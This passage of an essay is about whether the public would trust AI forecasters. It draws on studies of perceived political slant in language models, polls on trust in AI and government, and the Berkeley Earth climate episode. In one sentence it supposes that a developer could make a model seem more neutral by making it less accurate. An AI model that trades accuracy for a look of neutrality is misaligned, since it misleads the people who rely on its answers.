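In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander hopes that the public might trust AI forecasters more readily than human ones. He observes that people are suspicious when a human gives a candidate an 11% chance of winning, because they think nobody could know that so precisely, but science fiction has led them to expect machines to talk that way. He also thinks that machines "may partly escape" the suspicion of political bias that human forecasters face. He believes that bad calls by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s damaged the public's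 respect for expertise, and that a run of good calls by AI might slowly restore it.

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate answers by 24 language models, all now old, to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and Republicans became more interested in using them. The ratings measure how slanted the answers seem, not how accurate they are. If most Republicans see the statement that humans cause global warming as left-wing, a developer could make a model seem more neutral by making it less accurate.

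Trust in AI has not yet split along party lines as trust in scientists has. Pew reported in November 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A demonstration could therefore still reach both parties, but this may not last, since the parties also once agreed about climate change and later divided. Political leaders have already begun to signal to the public where they stand on AI. In July 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

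People's willingness to take advice from a machine depends on how researchers ask. Most Americans told Pew in 2025 that AI should have some role in forecasting the weather but none in deciding how to govern the country. People in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues usually picked the human adviser if they had to choose before seeing any advice. But when people are reading an argument, who wrote it seems to matter less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy messages, telling some that an AI was the author and others that a human expert was. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to how persuasive they were.

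None of these experiments showed people a long record of correct predictions, so they don't measure how much such a record would help. Alexander's own reaction suggests that its effect would be limited. He dismissed the low odds that two AI systems gave the US–China treaty his movement supports. His reason was respectable, since AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress better than superforecasters. But he admits that he rejected the AI forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view of the world, and he worries in the same essay that other people will do this. He also sees technically skilled people post claims online every day that they could have corrected by spending a minute with a chatbot.

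Whether the public accepts a demonstration of AI competence may depend more on who examines the AI than on which AI is examined. PBS News' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* (2026) reports that majorities of Americans have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about elections, foreign affairs or the environment. Many people would therefore see a federal certificate of superhuman forecasting as one more government announcement, and some of them would reason like Hal.

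### Being unconvinced and having no reason to be convinced

Polls count everyone who rejects a conclusion, but only those who have seen it demonstrated can be evidence against the claim that a demonstration gives laypeople good reason to believe. Few people have seen a chart comparing past climate projections with the temperatures that followed. Most have only heard from someone that the models were right or wrong. Their doubt shows that the evidence hasn't reached them in a form they can trust.

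Other people have seen the evidence and can identify something missing from it. For example, someone who notices that climate modellers wrote the best-known review of climate models has found a real gap, which an outside reviewer could fill. People who remember the CDC's reversals have reason to ask which of its claims rest on trials. Someone who accepts every climate projection but still opposes a carbon tax is not rejecting expertise.

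Acceptance of expertise needs the same scrutiny as rejection. If Democrats believe climate scientists because their party does, they are right by luck, and their agreement is no better evidence of whether the demonstration works than Republicans' disagreement is.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask doubters beforehand what would change their minds. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted much of the work on global temperatures, started Berkeley Earth, a project to recalculate them from the original measurements. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had funded groups opposed to climate policy, partly funded it. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, who ran a popular sceptical blog, wrote that he was prepared to accept whatever result the project produced, even if it proved him wrong. That October Muller's team confirmed the warming that other groups had found. Muller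 changed his mind, and later concluded that humans were almost entirely responsible. Watts rejected the result despite his earlier statement, objecting to the period it covered and to its release before peer review.
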